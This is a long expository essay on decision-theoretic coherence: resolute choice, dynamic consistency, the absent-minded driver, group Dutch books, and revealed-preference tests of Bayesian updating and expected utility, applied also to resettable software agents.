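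The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the same premise for a different reason. His "resolute" agents may prefer the certain million when they look at the later choice by itself, but they take the gamble because that was their plan. In Yudkowsky's story, a resolute person pays a penny to move the switch and then leaves it alone. Someone who looks ahead but can't bind themselves also avoids the loss, because they foresee that they would move the switch back and so don't pay to move it. They give up Hammond's other premise, because they would choose differently if someone locked the switch after the first move.

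So only people who neither keep to a plan nor look ahead lose the two pennies, and Hammond's argument works only if his premises are true. Machina's mother seems reasonable. We could defend both her and independence by treating "my daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "my daughter gets the treat because I chose her". But then we could excuse any violation in a similar way, which was the problem with Maurice's holiday.

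Hammond acknowledges in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that the argument also has trouble with zero-probability events. If you are certain that you will never reach some point in the tree, every plan for that point is equally good in advance, but you would still care what to do if you got there. This resembles the problem with priors that ignore a state. One remedy, which Catonini and Lanzani also use, is to give the agent a ranked list of priors. The agent then uses the highest-ranked prior consistent with what it has seen.

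In 1993 the economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton replaced the sure-thing principle in Savage's axioms with dynamic consistency, which means that an agent still wants to carry out its plan after learning something. They proved that the agent's beliefs must then be probabilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

In Ellsberg's urn problem, most people would rather bet on red than on black if yellow pays nothing, but on black than on red if yellow pays $100. Suppose they learn before choosing that the ball isn't yellow. Both problems are now a choice between $100 on red and $100 on black. If they make the same choice in both, they abandon one of their plans. They could instead follow Machina and let what yellow *would* have paid affect their choice, but then their willingness to bet on red would no longer show what they believed about the balls.

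Another option is to give up completeness. Suppose an agent has several priors and prefers one act to another only if every prior favours it. The agent can remain dynamically consistent by updating each prior separately, a result that *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) describes as a kind of "folk theorem".

### When the agent's goals change

All these arguments let beliefs change but keep the payoffs fixed. In the first version of *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo denied that coherence requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He gave the examples of people who change what they want by choice, because of blackmail or after brain damage. He still expected very capable agents to protect their goals. If an agent can get whatever it wants, any change in its goals can only make things worse by its present standards, whereas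 a change in a powerless agent's goals makes no difference to what happens. This is a practical reason for keeping one's goals, and an agent that changed them might still be coherent at every moment.

Some philosophers go further and deny that there are any rational requirements across time. Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why there seem to be some. Suppose you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. Doody argues that we like to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and that you look irrational because you passed up a chance to hide something unflattering. If this is right, the second swap may not be irrational, even if it is embarrassing.

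A commenter on Ngo's post replied that an agent that foresees a change in its goals could do better by trading with its later self. Suppose you care only about how many paintings you make in your life, but know that from next year you will care only about how many songs you write. You have 100 free hours each year. This year an hour produces one painting or two songs, and next year it will produce two paintings or one song. If you pursue your current goal each year, you get 100 paintings and 100 songs. If you write songs this year and paint next year, you get 200 of each, which is better by both standards.

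Wald's geometry applies here too, with the two selves in place of two states. If you can randomise between plans, any plan that can't be improved for one self without making the other worse off maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, the best plan produces 200 paintings and 200 songs. If you follow it, you behave as though you had a single, unchanging utility function that valued both.

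But by next year you will already have your 200 songs and no reason to paint. Unless you are resolute enough to keep the bargain, your present self needs a way to bind your later self. Some changes also leave no room for a bargain. If an hour always produces one painting or one song, pursuing each goal in turn produces 100 of each, and no plan gives both selves more. The commenter's reply therefore works only if the agent foresees the change, both selves can gain from a bargain, and the agent can be trusted to keep it after the change.

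A change of tastes sometimes has no visible effect on what a person spends. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines when a single utility function could explain the purchases of people whose tastes change. Suppose you have £300 for three months and always divide your remaining money in proportion to how much you care about each remaining month. In January you care about all three equally, so you spend £100. In February you care twice as much about February as about March, so you spend £133 and leave £67. Someone with unchanging tastes who gave the months weights of 3, 4 and 2 would have spent the same amounts.

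### The absent-minded driver

Difficulties arise when an agent forgets what it has done, even if its goals stay the same. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver on a motorway with two exits. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. As *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains, he therefore has to follow the same rule at both.

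If he always leaves the motorway he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. Suppose instead that he drives on with probability c whenever he reaches an exit. His expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which is highest when c is 2/3, at 4/3. Randomising helps because it gives him a chance of doing different things at the two exits. A driver with a good memory wouldn't need to randomise and would get 4.

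Now he reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on 2/3 of journeys, so it seems reasonable to have a credence of 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 3/5, that this is the first. If he uses that credence to choose a new value of c for both this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c),

which is highest when c is 1/3. He wants to abandon his plan although he knew all along that he would reach an exit. Conditionalisation doesn't help, because it requires a list of possible discoveries of which exactly one is true, and "I have just reached an exit" can be true twice on the same journey.

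Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver controls only what he does at the exit he has reached. They reasoned, as *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) explains, that he can't change his action at both exits at once, because he will forget having changed it at the first. Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Driving on now is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

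This check, which considers one decision at a time, can approve bad plans as well as good ones. Suppose you go left or right twice, and have forgotten your first choice by the time you make the second. Going right both times is worth 2, going left both times is worth 1, and anything else is worth nothing. If you expect to go left one time, you should also go left the other time, so going left twice passes the check. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that the payoff for going right twice can be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much an agent can lose by following a plan that passes.

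*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) considers two ways of checking an agent's choices one at a time, which can disagree only when the agent is absent-minded. The best advance plan passes both checks, but it can be very hard to compute. A forgetful agent may therefore settle on a clearly dominated policy, even though each of its choices is sensible given what it expects to do elsewhere.

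### Coherence between agents

The self that paints and the self that writes songs both lose if they don't cooperate. Separate people can also lose as a group, even if each is coherent. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.4. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from Bob for 40 cents and sell it to Ann for 70, making 30 cents whether or not it rains.

In *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, the decision theorist Robert Nau extended de Finetti's idea of coherence to groups. In his model, players reveal their probabilities and utilities to one another by accepting gambles, and they are jointly coherent if no outsider can combine those gambles into a sure profit. Game theorists usually assume that players with private information have a common prior, as if each player's type had been drawn at random from a population whose proportions everyone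 knows. Critics had found this assumption hard to reconcile with the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Nau shows that the common prior can instead be derived from joint coherence.

Ann and Bob can still disagree once they have different information. Suppose both start with a credence of 0.5 in rain and think the forecast is right 80% of the time, but only Ann hears that it will rain. Her credence is now 0.8 and Bob's is still 0.5. A bookmaker who has heard the forecast could profit by buying a bet on rain from Bob and selling it to Ann, but only because the bookmaker knows something Bob doesn't. If every bet must state what happens under each forecast, Ann and Bob will agree on the prices and there is no sure profit. If Ann thought the forecast was right 95% of the time, they would disagree even about these bets. The bookmaker could buy a ticket from Bob for 80 cents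 that is valid only after a forecast of rain, and sell it to Ann for 95 cents.

Joint coherence permits some behaviour that a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution of a game, rules out. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is best given the others' strategies, and players who randomise do so independently. Nau's condition relaxes the independence requirement. For example, two drivers who meet at a crossroads may both obey a traffic light. Neither gains by ignoring it, but their choices are not independent, since one goes exactly when the other stops.

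When the bookmaker takes 30 cents from Ann and Bob together, each of them thinks they have made a fair bet, and one of them will turn out to have made money. Neither has a reason to change their beliefs because the pair has lost, but a company that employed them both and paid for their bets would have a reason to change those beliefs.

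## Testing coherence on a limited record of choices

Someone watching a single agent usually has little to go on except its actions. Ngo proposed a definition of coherence for this case when he moved from MDPs to POMDPs. An agent that sees only signals of the state can't be expected to take the action that is actually best, so he required only that it take the action that is best according to its beliefs. Because we can't see those beliefs, he counts an agent as coherent if there is *some* prior and *some* coherent set of preferences such that, if the agent updates by conditionalisation, every action we observe looked best to it at the time.

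Ngo then rejected this definition as vacuous. We only ever observe a limited number of actions, and he argued that some pathological prior will always justify them.

Suppose the taxi passenger cares only about money and pays $50 for each of three rides. We can justify this by assuming the passenger believes that a stranger will hand over $1,000 at the end of one of the next ten rides, with each ride equally likely. The first ride then has an expected gain of $100 and costs $50. When nobody appears, Bayes' rule raises the chance for the next ride to 1/9, and then to 1/8, so the expected gain rises after each unsuccessful ride. Watching for longer wouldn't prove the passenger incoherent, because we could instead assume the passenger is certain that every ride has an independent one in ten chance of the prize, and so would keep riding forever.

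Here the agent has ordinary preferences but strange beliefs, unlike in Shah's construction, which used strange preferences, so restricting what agents can care about doesn't solve the problem. For example, someone who chooses a $5 note over a $10 note may believe that the $10 note is a forgery. Ngo considered requiring the prior to be "reasonable", but he thought the word too vague and found no agreement about what it means.

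### When we can see the beliefs

Ngo argued for this informally. Economists have proved related results about Bayesian updating, in settings where the onlooker knows much more than Ngo's does.

In a typical experiment on updating, researchers ask people how likely they think something is, give them information, and ask again. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that the answers depend on what people assume about the experiment as well as on how they update. If we place no limits on those assumptions, standard updating is consistent with any behaviour, including patterns that suggest overconfidence or an excessive attachment to old beliefs. The theory becomes testable when the experiment's design limits what people can assume, for example because the researchers generate the information in front of the participants.

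The economist Pooya Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, worked out exactly what an onlooker can refute. The paper, which first circulated as *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, makes several assumptions in the onlooker's favour:

- The onlooker sees precisely what each person believes about the state before and after a signal.
- There are very many people, who all start with the same beliefs and respond to signals in the same way.
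- Their signals are independent draws from the same source, so the onlooker knows how common each later belief is.

The onlooker doesn't know how likely these people thought each signal was. Molavi counts them as Bayesian if some joint probability distribution over states and signals matches their starting beliefs, gives enough weight to the signals that actually occur, and produces their later beliefs by Bayes' rule.

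Let μ₀(E) be their starting credence in an event E, and μ₁(E) the average of their later credences in it. Molavi's theorem is that the record is consistent with Bayesian updating if and only if there is a number c such that, for every event E,

μ₁(E) ≤ cμ₀(E).

When there are finitely many states, this means only that people must not come to believe in something they had completely ruled out. If they started by giving every state some chance, no later beliefs can show that they aren't Bayesian.

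For example, suppose everyone starts with a credence of 0.5 in rain. A quarter of them then move to 0.8, and the rest become certain that it will rain. This looks like a clear failure of Bayes' rule, since nobody should expect to become more confident whatever they hear. But each person may have expected these messages:

| Message | Chance they gave it | How often it arrives | Credence in rain afterwards |
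|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| Conclusive | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Discouraging | 1/2 | Never | 0.05 |

The average credence they expected to end up with was 1/8 × 0.8 + 3/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.05 = 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires. They were right about how to respond to the messages, and may have been right that it rains half the time, but they were wrong about the messages themselves.

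Molavi's proof uses the same trick in general. We choose a c greater than 1 that satisfies the inequality, multiply the true frequency of each signal by 1/c, and give the remaining probability to a signal that never arrives. After that signal, people's credence in E would have been

[cμ₀(E) − μ₁(E)] / (c − 1).

In the example, c is 2, and the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.95, or 0.05.

To refute anything, we have to assume that people know something about the signals. If they know how often each signal occurs, their average later credence must equal their starting credence. The record in the example fails this test because the average rose from 0.5 to 0.95. Molavi shows that a result of Shmaya and Yariv's needs the weaker assumption that people know which signals can occur, but perhaps not how often. Under that assumption, if there are two possible later credences, the starting credence must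 lie between them. The example fails this test too, because 0.5 is below both 0.8 and 1. A record in which half the people moved to 0.4 and half to 0.9 would pass, even though their average credence rose to 0.65.

There is a little more to test when there are infinitely many states. The main condition in Molavi's *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025) is that the prior must contain a "grain" of the average later belief, meaning that it is a mixture of that belief and something else. Suppose people start by thinking that the next earthquake will come in year N with probability 1/2ᴺ, and on average end up with a probability of 1/[N(N + 1)]. For year 20, the later probability is about 2,500 times the earlier one, and the ratio grows without limit for later years. The prior therefore can't contain even a tiny grain of the average later belief, so these people can't be Bayesian. In practice, this test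 depends on beliefs about extremely remote possibilities, which are hard to measure.

Some tests use changes in belief over time. According to *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, people who update correctly must on average become more certain as their beliefs move. We can measure movement by the square of each change in a credence p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). Someone whose credence goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back has moved by 0.16 twice but is as uncertain as before. If this happens regularly, the person is making a mistake. But movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average only if people also have the right expectations about signals. Molavi's negative result also holds for longer records, so the person may be a Bayesian with mistaken expectations.

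Seeing some of the signals doesn't help either if people may also have private ones. But in the earlier version of the paper, Molavi shows that the test becomes strict if we can ask about everything people consider relevant, including the signals themselves. Each later belief must then equal the starting belief conditional on what the person has learned. If there is nothing to learn except whether it will rain, a credence of 0.5 in rain can only stay at 0.5, fall to 0 or rise to 1.

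### What purchases can refute

These results leave people free to believe almost anything about their signals. Economists who study purchases allow less freedom, so a finite record can fail their tests.

Suppose a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2. The next day, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears. The shopper spent $10 each day, when the other basket would have cost $8. If the shopper always wants more fruit, the first day's purchase shows that they prefer the basket with more pears, and the second day's shows that they prefer the one with more apples. No fixed utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can explain both purchases.

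The general condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. One basket is revealed at least as good as another if the shopper bought it when they could have afforded the other, and strictly better if the other would have left them with money to spare. GARP forbids any cycle of these comparisons that includes a strict one. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 implies that a finite record satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with every good makes each purchase optimal. We can always choose a concave function, which gives any mixture of two baskets at least the weighted average of their utilities.

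To find such a function, we need a utility level Uₖ and a positive number λₖ for each purchase k. If xₖ is the basket and pₖ the list of prices, the numbers must satisfy

Uⱼ ≤ Uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ)

for every pair of purchases j and k, where the dot means multiplying each price by the matching quantity and adding up the results. The λs say how much an extra dollar is worth when the shopper makes each purchase. The utility of any basket x is then the lowest value of Uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(x − xₖ) over all the purchases.

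A single purchase can't violate GARP, but a moderately long record easily can. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT (2023)* simulated people who spent their money at random on 25 occasions, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. GPT, OpenAI's language model, and a group of human subjects did much better. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models (2024)* tests whether language models' moral choices satisfy the same condition and measures how far they fall short.

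GARP rules out Shah's construction by specifying what the preferences are about. It treats an apple on Monday as the same good as an apple on Tuesday, and it doesn't allow the shopper a taste for making exactly these purchases. The assumption that more is better also rules out Ngo's case, in which someone indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything.

### Testing beliefs and utilities together

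GARP tests whether choices fit a utility function over baskets, which needn't involve beliefs. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives the corresponding test for subjective expected utility when the observer sees neither the agent's credences nor its utilities.

The goods are now payments that depend on the state. Suppose an experimenter gives someone tokens on Monday and again on Tuesday to spend on payments that depend on Saturday's weather. The experimenter will carry out only one of the two purchases, so the payments from the two days won't be added together.

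| | Price of $1 if it rains | Price of $1 if it stays dry | Payment bought for rain | Payment bought for dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 tokens | 1 token | $3 | $2 |
| Tuesday | 1 token | 2 tokens | $10 | $11 |

The purchases satisfy GARP because the preferences they reveal contain no cycle. On Tuesday the person spends 32 tokens when Monday's payments would have cost 7, so they prefer Tuesday's payments. On Monday they spend 8 tokens and couldn't have afforded Tuesday's payments, which would have cost 31. Afriat's method gives a utility function that fits both days. If r is the payment for rain and d the payment for dry weather, one such function is the lower of 2r + d − 8 and ½r + d + 4. It is 0 for Monday's purchase and 20 for Tuesday's, and no other purchase within either day's budget would have given a higher value.

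Suppose we require subjective expected utility, with one credence and one utility function u for money. Echenique and Saito also require u to be concave, so an extra dollar is never worth more when a person has more money. On Monday the person buys a larger payment for rain than for dry weather, so an extra cent is worth no more to them if it rains than if it is dry. They could have given up a cent in the rain for two cents in dry weather, and should have unless they thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. On Tuesday the prices and payments are reversed, so they must think dry weather at least twice as likely as rain.

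If u has a slope u′ at these points, the best purchase makes the ratio of the expected values of an extra dollar equal to the ratio of the prices. Writing μ for the credences, we get

μ(rain) / μ(dry) = 2 × u′(2) / u′(3) ≥ 2 on Monday, and

μ(rain) / μ(dry) = ½ × u′(11) / u′(10) ≤ ½ on Tuesday.

So no single credence fits both purchases, whichever concave utility function we choose.

The contradiction doesn't depend on concavity, though concavity makes it sharper. For 7 tokens on Monday, the person could have bought $2 for rain and $3 for dry weather. If dry weather were at least as likely as rain, this would have given them at least as good a chance of the larger payment, with a token left over. They must therefore think rain more likely on Monday and, by the same reasoning, dry weather more likely on Tuesday. No one would make both choices if they had a fixed credence, cared only about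 how likely they were to get each amount of money, and always preferred more. Echenique and Saito credit this kind of test to Larry Epstein.

If the experimenter carried out both purchases, the person would get $13 whatever the weather. With the same tokens, they could have bought $2 for rain and $4 for dry weather on Monday, then $12 for rain and $10 for dry weather on Tuesday, for a total of $14 either way. Their strategy would therefore be dominated, like that of the person who paid to exchange both of Ellsberg's bets.

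Echenique and Saito's general axiom cancels out what the onlooker can't see. We list pairs of payments from the record, with the larger payment first in each pair. Each state must appear as often among the larger payments as among the smaller ones, and so must each purchase. For every pair, we divide the price of the larger payment by the price of the smaller one. The axiom requires that these ratios never multiply to more than 1. In the weather example, we can pair Monday's $3 with its $2, and Tuesday's $11 with its $10. Both price ratios are 2, so their product is 4, which violates the axiom.

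The theorem states that a record satisfies this axiom if and only if some credence that gives every state a positive probability, together with some increasing concave utility function, makes every purchase optimal. The axiom can also be checked efficiently.

Someone can fail the test and still have a stable credence. In another of the paper's examples, an agent buys a payment of $2 in each state when payments in the second state cost twice as much as those in the first. When the prices are equal, the agent buys a payment of $8 in the first state and nothing in the second. These choices fail the axiom, but they fit someone who thinks the two states equally likely and has an unusual attitude to risk. The weather record fits an agent with state-dependent utility, such as someone who needs taxi money if it rains.

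*Decision Making under Uncertainty (2019)* applied these tests to choices made in a laboratory and by a large survey panel. Most people's choices were consistent with maximizing some utility function, but not with maximizing subjective expected utility.

### When we can't see the information

Echenique and Saito assume that the agent's credence stays the same throughout the record. But many agents learn something before each choice, and an onlooker may not know what they learned. Caplin and Martin (2011) developed a test for this case in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*. They begin from a problem much like Ngo's, which is that without some restriction, "[a]ny pattern of behavior can be rationalized by some distorted perception of reality".

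Their restriction is that the agent understands how its perceptions relate to the results of its actions. The perceptions can be as poor as we like. The onlooker watches the agent face the same kind of problem many times and records P(a, s), how often it takes action a when the state is s. If u(a, s) is the utility of taking a in state s, then for every action a that the agent takes and every alternative b,

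Σ u(a, s)P(a, s) ≥ Σ u(b, s)P(a, s),

where the sums run over the states. This is the condition of no improving action switches. It means that the agent couldn't have done better by taking b on every occasion when it took a.

The condition must hold for any agent that takes the best action given its information. If a was the best action after each signal that led the agent to take it, then a was also best on average over those occasions. Conversely, any record that satisfies the condition could have come from an agent whose only signal is a recommendation of the action it takes, since following the recommendation is then always best. So we can test the agent without knowing its signals.

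In one of Caplin and Martin's numerical cases, one of two boxes contains a cake and the other a carrot, and we don't know which the person likes better. If each box is equally likely to contain the cake, and the person opens the box with the cake 80% of the time, their choices are consistent with preferring cake. Switching to the other box every time would get them cake only 20% of the time.

Now suppose the cake is in the left box 80% of the time, and the person opens each box half the time wherever the cake is. When they open the left box, they get cake 80% of the time and would have got it 20% of the time by switching, so they must like cake at least as much as carrots. When they open the right box, the figures are reversed, so they must like carrots at least as much as cake. Only someone indifferent between the two could behave like this, and Caplin and Martin exclude complete indifference.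 Someone with poor eyesight, however, can open the wrong box quite often without being incoherent. The subjects in Caplin and Martin's experiment made many mistakes but never violated the condition.

The test can also reveal utilities. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, give an example with two equally likely states, which we can call rain and dry weather. A person can bet on either one or take a safe prize, and does so with these frequencies:

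| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on rain | 25% | 0% |
| Bets on dry weather | 5% | 20% |
| Takes the safe prize | 20% | 30% |

Let winning a bet be worth 1 and losing be worth 0. When the person takes the safe prize, the weather is dry 60% of the time, so a bet on dry weather would have been worth 0.6, and the safe prize must be worth at least that much. When they do bet on dry weather, they win 80% of the time, so the safe prize can't be worth more than 0.8.

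A further record can narrow this range if we assume something about how the person gets information. Suppose the same person wins 80% of their bets when there is no safe prize. When the safe prize is available, they win 45% of the time and take the safe prize 50% of the time. If the safe prize is worth u, these choices are worth 0.45 + 0.5u on average. If the person could have paid the same kind of attention in both cases with no extra effort, this average must be at least 0.8, so u is at least 0.7. If their information was exactly the same in both cases, they must sometimes have bet on dry weather and sometimes taken the safe prize after the same signal. Those two options must then have been equally good, so u is exactly 0.8.

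### What the tests hold fixed

All these tests can refute something, but only because they assume things that Ngo's definition leaves open:

| | What the onlooker sees | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | Purchases and prices | The list of goods, the agent's tastes, and the assumption that more is better |
| Echenique and Saito | Payments in each state and their prices | The list of states, one credence for the whole record, and one concave utility function for money in every state |
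| Caplin and Martin | How often each action occurs in each state | The states and prizes, one utility for each prize, and a correct understanding of the signals |
| Ngo | A sequence of actions | Only that some prior and some coherent preferences exist, and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule |

Relaxing one of these assumptions can be enough to make a record consistent with coherence. Suppose the person who bought payments for Saturday's weather heard a forecast on Monday night, and thinks such forecasts are right 80% of the time. If on Monday, before the forecast, they thought rain twice as likely as dry weather, a dry forecast divides those odds by 4. On Tuesday they therefore think dry weather twice as likely as rain, which fits their purchase exactly. An onlooker who doesn't know whether there was a forecast can't say that they were incoherent.

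Similarly, the person who opens the two boxes equally often may think that the cake is equally likely to be in either. They fail Caplin and Martin's test because their belief is false, not because it conflicts with their other beliefs. That may be acceptable in a prediction about capable agents, which ought to notice where the cake usually is. But it means that the test partly measures knowledge, as does Catonini and Lanzani's search for bets that lose on average.

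Ngo is therefore right about his own definition, but it doesn't follow that finite behaviour never refutes coherence. To refute it, an observer needs independent knowledge of what the agent could have bought, what it believed about its options, or how often the same situation came up. Experimenters can arrange to have all of this, but someone reading a year's log of taxi rides usually can't.

### Choices that happen only once

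Caplin and Martin's test requires the agent to face the same problem many times, but many important choices happen only once. De Finetti held that people can still assign probabilities to one-time events, because he treated probability as a person's degree of belief in a particular event. For example, someone can have a credence that the Bay Bridge will close this Saturday, even though this Saturday will happen only once.

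Choices about an unrepeatable event can also reveal incoherence, since the person who buys 60-cent tickets on both rain and no rain loses money on a single day. But we need to see more than one choice about the event, because someone with coherent credences could buy either ticket alone at that price.

De Finetti also held that repeated trials, such as tosses of a coin, are separate events that we decide to treat alike. He called events exchangeable for a person whose credences about them don't depend on the order of successes and failures. An onlooker who counts how often someone carries an umbrella in the rain makes a similar judgement about that person's mornings. If the person spent the first fifty mornings learning which forecasts to trust, combining them with the next fifty may produce a record that fits neither period.

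When we can't observe enough real choices, we can ask about hypothetical ones, as Ellsberg did. This suits the VNM and Savage theorems, which rely on hypothetical preferences. But people have nothing at stake when they answer hypothetical questions, so they may not think hard about them, and they may be wrong about what they would do. For example, someone who expects to refuse a second taxi ride may still get in when the taxi arrives.

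A common compromise is to ask for many choices and carry out one at random, as in the weather example, so that any answer might count. The method works if people answer each question as though it were the only one, but that assumption is close to the independence axiom. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences would normally choose a bet with known odds over a slightly better bet on the urn with an unknown mixture. But if they can bet on red in one question and on black in another, the random draw works like Ellsberg's coin and gives them an even chance of winning whatever the mixture. They may then accept both bets on the unknown urn, which would hide their preference for known odds.

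### Resetting a software agent

We can often return a computer program to the moment before a choice, which we can't do with a person. If we save its complete state, we can offer it a choice between San Francisco and San Jose, restore the saved state, and then offer it a choice between San Jose and Berkeley. It won't remember the earlier offer, and its first choice won't have changed its tastes. This helps with Ngo's worry that receiving one outcome may change an agent's preferences about the others.

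Resetting also lets us measure frequencies for choices that the program will face only once in the real world. If the program randomises, we can run it a thousand times from the same point and count what it does. If it depends on a noisy signal, we can vary the state and record how often it takes each action in each state. This gives us the table of actions and states that Caplin and Martin need.

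Repeatedly running a program that we reset each time may not satisfy Caplin and Martin's assumption about what the agent understands. They justify that assumption by imagining people who have learned from experience what happens when they make each choice. A program that we reset after every run can't learn from earlier runs. It must already understand its signals, perhaps from training, or work out what they mean from what it sees on each run. Otherwise, every run may repeat the same misunderstanding.

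Copies of a program fit Molavi's assumptions better than any group of people does. They start with identical beliefs and respond to signals in the same way, and we can draw their signals independently. But Molavi's theorem still applies to them. If we know only their credences in rain before and after the signals, we can't rule out that they expected a signal that never came.

With a program, though, we can control everything it receives, so there are no private signals unless it generates them itself. Before sending any message, we can ask one copy for the probability of each message, and another for the probability of rain and that message together. If the copies give a discouraging message a 1/2 chance, we have found the belief that explained the example. If they give it no chance, their jump from 0.5 to an average of 0.95 was not Bayesian. This test works only if the copies' answers match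 the beliefs they act on. We could offer them bets instead, but then we would have to separate their beliefs from their values.

Resetting the program clears its memory but doesn't stop it from drawing inferences from the offer itself. If we offer it a lottery with a 90% chance of $5 million, it may doubt that we have the money or take the offer as a sign that we are testing it. Two offers that we consider identical except for the odds may then differ in other ways to the program. This is the same problem as in Ngo's ice cream example, except that the difference comes from what the program infers from the offer rather than from what it remembers.

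We also can't ask about every lottery, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that even a complete set of answers wouldn't reveal the program's preferences. That may not matter for predicting its answers to similar questions.

Finally, the answers all come from one saved moment, while Yudkowsky's claim is about behaviour over time. To find out whether a program would pay for the round trip, we have to let a copy take the first taxi and keep its memories. We can observe many journeys by running many copies, whereas a human passenger would give us only one. But we still have to decide whether coming back to Berkeley counts as a new outcome.

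## Imprecise beliefs, incomplete preferences and limited computation

A person passes Echenique and Saito's test if one exact credence and one utility function together explain everything they bought. But people often have no exact credence. If you know nothing about the weather in Ulaanbaatar, no price may seem fair to you for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains there tomorrow. You may also be unable to rank some of the things you could win. It seems harsh to call you incoherent for either reason, but a definition of coherence that permits vague beliefs and incomplete rankings also permits more behaviour, some of which may leave you worse off.

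### Two prices instead of one

De Finetti's theory gives each person a single fair price for any bet, but the statistician Peter Walley developed a theory that allows two prices. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain it in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations* in terms of gambles, whose payoffs depend on something uncertain. Your lower prevision for a gamble is the price below which you are always willing to buy it, and your upper prevision is the price above which you are always willing to sell it. Between those prices, you needn't buy or sell. If your two prices for the $1 ticket on rain are 30 cents and 50 cents, your lower and upper probabilities of rain are 0.3 and 0.5.

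Walley's theory has two standards for such prices. The weaker one, avoiding sure loss, requires that no combination of purchases at your buying prices is certain to lose money. The buyer of 60-cent tickets on both rain and no rain fails it. But someone who would pay at most 90 cents for a guaranteed dollar passes, because refusing a bargain doesn't lose money.

Coherence, in Walley's sense, also requires you to price each bet at least as high as your other prices imply. Suppose it can't both rain and snow tomorrow, and you would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, 20 cents for one on snow, and 40 cents for one on "rain or snow". You avoid sure loss, because someone who gave rain a probability of 0.3 and snow 0.2 would be willing to pay all three prices. But you would pay 50 cents for the first two tickets together, and they pay exactly what the third one does, so 40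 cents is too low for the third. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes the difference in terms of bets. The test for sure loss considers only bets in favour, while the test for coherence also allows up to one bet against. Here, you would lose 10 cents for certain if you bought the first two tickets and sold the third for 40 cents, but you never agreed to sell at that price.

If you have a buying price P(f) for every gamble f on finitely many possibilities, your prices are coherent exactly when

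- P(f) is at least the lowest amount that f can pay,
- P(f + g) ≥ P(f) + P(g), and
- P(λf) = λP(f) for every λ ≥ 0.

If your buying and selling prices always coincide, the second condition becomes an equation, and coherent prices correspond to a single ordinary probability function. Otherwise, they correspond to a set of probability functions. Your buying price for a gamble is its lowest expected payoff under any probability function in the set, and your selling price is its highest. For example, the usual answers about Ellsberg's urn fit the buying prices of someone whose probability for black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

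The gap between the prices creates a problem for someone watching your choices. De Cooman and Zaffalon point out that if you have to buy or sell at a price inside the gap, your choice will be arbitrary. You may choose differently next time. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who help train language models by picking the better of two answers and can't reply that the two are incomparable. They prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine that assumes complete preferences.

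### Choosing with a set of probabilities

If you have a set of probabilities, different options may have the highest expected utility under different members of the set. Isaac Levi proposed that an option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane used this idea to build a theory of choice functions, which pick out the acceptable options from any menu. A choice function is coherent if, for some fixed set of probabilities, or of probabilities paired with utilities, the acceptable options are always the admissible ones.

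Suppose your probability of rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and you can have one of these:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $0 | $10 |
| Sure payment C | $4 | $4 |

If you can choose only between A and C, both are admissible, since A is worth $3 at one end of the range and $7 at the other. The same goes for B and C. But if all three are available, C is inadmissible, because either A or B is worth at least $5 whatever the probability of rain. So we can't work out which options are admissible on a larger menu by comparing them two at a time.

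Larger menus can also reveal more about your beliefs. Suppose the sure payment rises to $6. One person's probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, while another person is torn between two forecasters, one who says 0.3 and one who says 0.7. They find the same options acceptable on every menu of two. When all three options are available, the first person can accept C, which is best at a probability of 0.5, but the second can't, because for each forecaster either A or B is worth $7.

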